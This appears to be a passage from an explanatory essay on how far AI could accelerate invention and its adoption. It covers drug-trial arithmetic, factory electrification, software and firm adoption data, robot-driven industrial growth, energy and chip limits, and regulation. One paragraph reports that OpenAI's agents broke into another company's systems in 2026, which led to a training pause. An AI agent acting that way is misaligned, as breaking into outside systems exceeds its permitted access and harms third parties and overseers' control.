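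AI could also help by finding better drug candidates. If these doubled the success rate in Phase II, twice as many drugs would reach patients from the same number of starts. Drugs with larger effects also need smaller trials. To detect a fall in the death rate from 10 percent to 9 percent, a standard trial needs about 13,500 patients in each group. If the drug halves the death rate to 5 percent, about 430 in each group are enough. Doctors can recruit this smaller number sooner, which leaves more patients for other trials.

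More accurate predictive models may be even more valuable. Drug companies choose candidates by testing them in cells, animals or computers, and these tests predict the effect on patients imperfectly. If the correlation between a test and the true effect is 0.4, and a company picks the best of 100 candidates, raising the correlation to 0.8 would double the expected quality of its choice. To get the same gain with the old test, the company would have to screen about two million candidates. These figures assume both test scores and true effects follow bell curves. Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley made a similar argument in 2016 to explain why drug discovery had become less efficient even though companies could screen many more molecules. But a better model has to learn from patients' results, so even failed trials can help if companies share the data.

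To combine these gains, suppose AI makes the work before trials ten times as fast, so new candidates start entering trials after 0.4 years, and ten times as many enter each year as before. Candidates already in trials keep becoming drugs at the old rate for the first 6.4 years.

| Improvement | When the extra drugs start to arrive | Years' worth of new drugs in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many candidates | After 6.4 years | 42 |
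| The same, with twice the success rate | After 6.4 years | 78 |
| Ten times as many, with trials half as long | After 3.4 years | 72 |
| All three improvements | After 3.4 years | 138 |

Although the time per drug falls only from 10 years to 6.4, the decade can produce several times as many drugs, and the more optimistic rows fall in the range Amodei forecasts for biology. Almost all the extra drugs arrive late in the decade, so a patient who needs one within five years gains nothing in the scenarios in the first two rows, despite the enormous acceleration.

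The calculation also assumes that there are enough doctors, clinics and volunteers for ten times as many trials. If the new drugs have effects so large that each trial needs a tenth as many patients, the total number of patients needed stays the same. But if the drugs are only slightly better than today's, the shortage of patients will limit the number of trials, however many candidates AI designs.

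## What slows the path from discovery to use

A drug that succeeds in trials still needs a regulator's approval, a factory to make it and doctors willing to prescribe it. Most other inventions also require people to build things, get permission and change how they work, and they add little to what people can make and do until that happens.

### Adoption at the speed of people

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect this process to take decades for AI itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world enormously but gradually. They divide the process into four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt.

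Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can go. A model that passes the bar exam is not yet a product for lawyers. As Narayanan puts it in slides for a World Bank conference, a lawyer's job isn't to answer bar exam questions all day. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* argues more generally that the easier a task is to measure, the less it tends to resemble professional work. Products also have to be reliable, and some become reliable only through use. Self-driving cars took decades partly because companies had to improve them by driving them on real roads, and could safely start with only a few.

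In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day. Narayanan's slides report that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If generative AI saved a quarter of that time, it raised productivity by less than 1 percent.

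These figures are at least a year old, and the first reflects a kind of delay that can disappear quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically without users having to change their habits.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improving AI would remove the remaining delays, because most of them come from outside the AI. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. They admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

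### How factories took up electric power

Their main historical example is the electrification of American factories. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) reports that electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899. The motors' share took roughly another two decades to reach half. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that it rose to nearly 80 percent by 1929.

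In older factories, a steam engine or water wheel turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Many owners who switched to electricity at first kept the shafts and belts, and used a large motor to turn each section of shaft. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the later change to a separate motor for every machine. The change saved some energy, but the main benefit was that owners no longer had to arrange machines around a shaft. They could build lighter, single-storey factories, place machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without stopping the others.

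Manufacturing productivity then rose quickly. For about three decades, output had grown less than 1 percent a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew more than 5 percent a year faster, and productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups.

Factories were slow to adopt electric power, even though David notes that farsighted engineers already foresaw at the turn of the twentieth century how it would transform them. Power from large central stations first had to become cheap, which required investment and political changes that freed electricity companies from municipal regulation. The older factories also still worked, so their owners had less reason to replace them.

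Suppose a steam-powered factory costs $100 to run for each batch of goods. A new electric factory would cost $75 per batch to run, plus $40 per batch for the building and machines. The owner has already paid for the steam factory, so keeping it is cheaper, even if anyone starting from nothing would choose electricity. If a better design cut the electric factory's running costs to $50 per batch, its total cost would be $90, and the owner should replace the steam factory at once.

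A large enough improvement can spread much faster than a small one. Smith writes in Noahpinion that a technology usually has to become useful enough to be worth adopting, after which each adopter's productivity rises very quickly for a short time. If AI produced inventions far better than what they replaced, many more of them would be worth adopting immediately.

The factories are an imperfect guide to the value of reorganisation, because other things changed in the 1920s too. The United States restricted immigration, and industrial wages relative to prices rose to 50 to 70 percent above their level a decade earlier. Employers became more selective and kept workers for longer. David and Wright think electricity and these changes together caused the surge in productivity.

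### Could AI do the adopting?

AI might be able to reorganise the company that uses it, something electric motors could not do for factories. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes this argument to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expects highly capable AI to adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems of its own deployment.

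Damon Binder (2026) similarly argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that companies would take on such AI much as they take on skilled workers, who can join a firm without it having to rebuild its offices. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies.

This reply is strong for cognitive jobs that AI can learn, but weaker for the things AI invents. An AI that joins a car company as an engineer may be productive within a day, but the new battery it designs still needs a factory.

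Competition could also shorten the delay. A company run mostly by AI would have no old habits to change, so it could take customers from established firms that were slow to adapt. But this works only where new companies can enter, and nobody can start a rival air traffic control service over the same country. Competition can also waste the gains from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of legal services, where AI may help both sides of a dispute produce more work without making the outcome better.

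Binder adds that slow adoption would at worst delay rapid growth by a few years. Whether he is right depends on the kind of delay. Suppose every invention takes ten years to spread, and inventors become ten times as productive in 2030. People would then start getting ten times as many useful inventions in 2040. The delay would postpone the acceleration but not reduce it.

Suppose a hospital can retrain its staff for only two new systems a year. If inventors offer it twenty, it will still adopt two, so its patients won't get the full benefit of faster invention. The hospital could choose the two best, which might be much better than the ones it would have adopted before. AI could also design systems that need little training, or do the work itself. We can learn little from past technologies about how far this limit could rise, because their users have always been people.

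### What software and company surveys show

Software is a good early test because it needs no factory and usually no permit. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match.

Amdahl's law would predict this if coding had originally taken about 36 percent of the time needed for a release and then became 2.8 times as fast. The rest of the time might go to testing, reviewing code and deciding what to build. The 36 percent is only an illustration, because programmers may also produce more code than they need when code is easy to produce, or put more improvements into each release.

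He and colleagues studied a firm whose developers doubled the amount of work they merged into the firm's shared code. A merged change is closer to use than a draft is, but it may still be too small for customers to notice. Downloads measure use more closely, and they depend on how much time people have for new programs. AI can't easily increase that time, although AI agents might become users of software themselves.

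In a regular United States Census Bureau survey, the share of firms that said they use AI rose from 18 percent to 22 percent over eight months, according to figures published in August 2026. At that rate, half of firms would use AI after nearly five more years. Electric motors took two decades to go from supplying 5 percent of factory power to supplying half. The comparison makes AI adoption look faster than it is, because a firm can answer yes when only a few employees use AI for a few tasks, whereas the electricity figure measured how much of the work the motors did.

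Such figures don't strongly support either side of the argument about adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that the rise was small despite enormous progress in AI over the same months. Their critics can reply that the benefits of electricity also took decades to appear in productivity statistics, and that the AI most firms could buy in that period could not yet do a whole job by itself.

### Robots that build robots

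How soon a physical invention comes into use depends on how quickly people can build it. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages in which AI might speed up building. AI would first direct human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots and factories. With present-day technology, this whole system would double about once a year. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves within days or weeks.

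Growth in the number of robots compounds because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. If robots also help to improve robot technology, each doubling takes less time than the last. Leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war, Davidson and colleagues estimate an 80 percent chance that robots building chip factories could by themselves sustain accelerating progress in AI.

Binder tests the second stage with American government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017 and records of the equipment each owned. From these he calculates how much steel, electricity, machinery and so on an economy needs to make more of everything. If labour is no longer scarce and the economy reinvests all its output, the remaining limit on growth is how long the machines take to make a second set.

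| Binder's assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| The economy reinvests everything | About a year |
| The same, with time for construction | Well under two years |
| Half of output goes to people instead | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to two years than one |

Today's economy grows far more slowly because about four-fifths of output is consumed and there would be nobody to staff extra factories. Binder thinks robots would change this quickly. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. That calculation leaves out repairs and computing, but even if earning back the price took ten times as long, it would take just over a year.

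The first doubling would take much longer than the later ones, because there are few robots now and few machine tools to make them. Binder expects total output to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

He also considers the possibility that robots can never do some essential tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone could move to those tasks, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short again. This assumes that lawyers and shop assistants can learn the remaining tasks, which may be the ones that need rare skills.

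Binder deliberately assumes no new technology, so his industrial explosion by itself would produce vastly more of what people can already make, but few new inventions. But it would supply the equipment whose scarcity limits research in some economists' models. In one earlier example, a century of progress in a decade needed at least 20 times as much equipment. If the first doubling takes four years and each later one takes a year, equipment reaches that level in a little over seven years. If the later doublings take two years each, it takes more than ten years, which is too late for that example.

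### Energy, materials and chips

In an interview with Forethought, Binder argues that raw materials are not a hard barrier. Mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so the economy could afford much more expensive ore. But he expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, and the climate to limit how much coal and gas can be burned.

Higher prices would be bearable because the share that goes to mining is small, but the ore might still not arrive in time. S&P Global found in 2023 that 127 mines had taken an average of 15.7 years to get from discovery to production. Much of that time went on exploration, permits and finance. Robots could dig faster, and AI could help geologists decide where to drill, but neither would automatically shorten a planning dispute.

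Heat would eventually become a problem too. American energy use averages about three trillion watts, and ten years of yearly doubling would multiply that by 1,024. If the energy came from nuclear power or fossil fuels, the waste heat would be about six watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, which is more than the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Yearly doubling therefore can't continue for long on Earth with present methods, though more efficient machines or growth in space could avoid the problem.

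AI companies already face delays in getting electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 had applied to connect to the grid nearly five years earlier. Some AI companies avoid the grid queue by generating power beside their data centres, but then have to wait for turbines and other equipment.

Memory chips are also scarce. In December 2025, the chipmaker Micron announced it would stop selling memory directly to consumers to supply more to data centres. It had broken ground on a new factory in Idaho in 2022 and expected the first output in 2027. AI might help get more chips from existing factories within months, but a shortage of factories takes years to fix unless robots can build them much faster.

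These limits don't seem to be stopping AI progress yet. ETV Bharat reports that METR looked for obstacles such as a shortage of training compute at Anthropic and did not find them. However, one company may be able to get scarce chips by outbidding others, which would not work if the entire economy needed chips to run AI workers.

### Research or everything else?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI think most discussions overemphasise research. American labour productivity has grown about 1.9 percent a year since 1988, and they estimate that research and development contributed only 0.4 percentage points of this, or about a fifth. Around half came from workers having more capital, such as machines and buildings. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on other labour as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI would add far more to the economy by doing ordinary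 work than by doing research.

Their estimate of one fifth probably understates what invention contributes, because new technology is one reason companies buy more equipment. In the standard model of economic growth, with labour given a weight of 0.6, total factor productivity growth of 0.8 percent a year eventually produces about 1.3 percent growth in output per worker. Half of that, the part they attribute to research, is about 35 percent of the total. This is still less than half, so their conclusion about output still holds.

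This argument has less force against forecasts of faster invention. Doing every existing job with machines would make people much richer, but would not by itself produce a cure for dementia. Erdil and Barnett answer that even science would speed up mainly because of broad automation, which would build the infrastructure that experiments need. Binder's doubling times give that answer some support.

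They also expected AI to take over most ordinary jobs before it could fully replace researchers. They listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six could be done by abstract reasoning alone. The others included preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. Mathematics has turned out differently, because AI is already proving important theorems while most firms say they don't use it. Their prediction still looks plausible for laboratory science, since a robot that can prepare tissue samples could probably also do many jobs in factories and kitchens.

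### Permission and refusal

Some delays are deliberate. Regulators require clinical trials before they approve a drug, for example, and their own procedures add more time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the American drug regulator held a key committee meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. AI could summarise the evidence for the committee in minutes, but only people with the authority to change the rule could shorten the notice period.

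If technology sped up tenfold and people did not, MacAskill and Moorhouse write, such procedures would run as though everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help officials decide faster, but officials might reasonably want more time for larger and stranger decisions.

The public can also refuse a technology. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition to data centres, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents helped block or delay in about two years to March 2025. Binder thinks refusal is hard to maintain because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. If one state banned robots, another would take the profits, and a country that fell two years behind in an economy that doubled every year would have a quarter of its rival's output.

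Historical evidence only partly supports this argument. Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023, even though neighbouring France still got most of its electricity from nuclear power. Countries can forgo a modest advantage for a long time. But none has ever faced a rival whose industry doubled every year, so Binder may be right that countries would not keep refusing under that much pressure.

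AI companies slowed some of their work in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer, after its agents had broken into another company's systems, and later shelved a model it had planned to release in October. On 12 September, Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". METR found that Anthropic's own pace had roughly doubled in the same period, so halving it would only have restored the pace of a year earlier.

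Smith calculates that halving the speed of AI progress would postpone an intelligence explosion from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030 if it were otherwise due sooner. He thinks governments could agree to slow down if they were frightened enough, but not to stop. A slowdown might delay technological progress by less than it delays AI. If hospitals and factories are already years behind the best available models, they can keep catching up while AI development slows.

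### Which delays could AI shorten?

More intelligence could shorten some delays much more than others. The times below are rough judgements that assume at least human-level AI.

| Delay | What more intelligence could do | How soon it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Making a product reliable | Find faults and fix them, with real use as a test | Months |
| Learning to use it | Teach people, or do the work for them | Months |
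| Reorganising companies | Plan the change, or run new companies without old habits | Years |
| Replacing equipment that still works | Make the new equipment so much better that waiting costs more | Years to decades |
| Building factories, mines and power stations | Direct workers, then supply robots | Several years, then faster |
| Getting approval | Prepare better evidence, but not change the law | Years |
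| Overcoming deliberate refusal | Offer safer designs or larger benefits | Depends on people's choices |

Shortening only the easy delays may achieve little. Suppose a new kind of boiler takes one year to design, one to approve and three to bring into mass production, and households then take 15 years to replace their old boilers as they wear out. If AI made the first three steps ten times as fast, the whole process would still take 15.5 years, down from 20. It could finish much sooner only if the new boiler saved so much money that households replaced boilers that still worked, and if there were enough installers, human or robotic, to fit the new ones.
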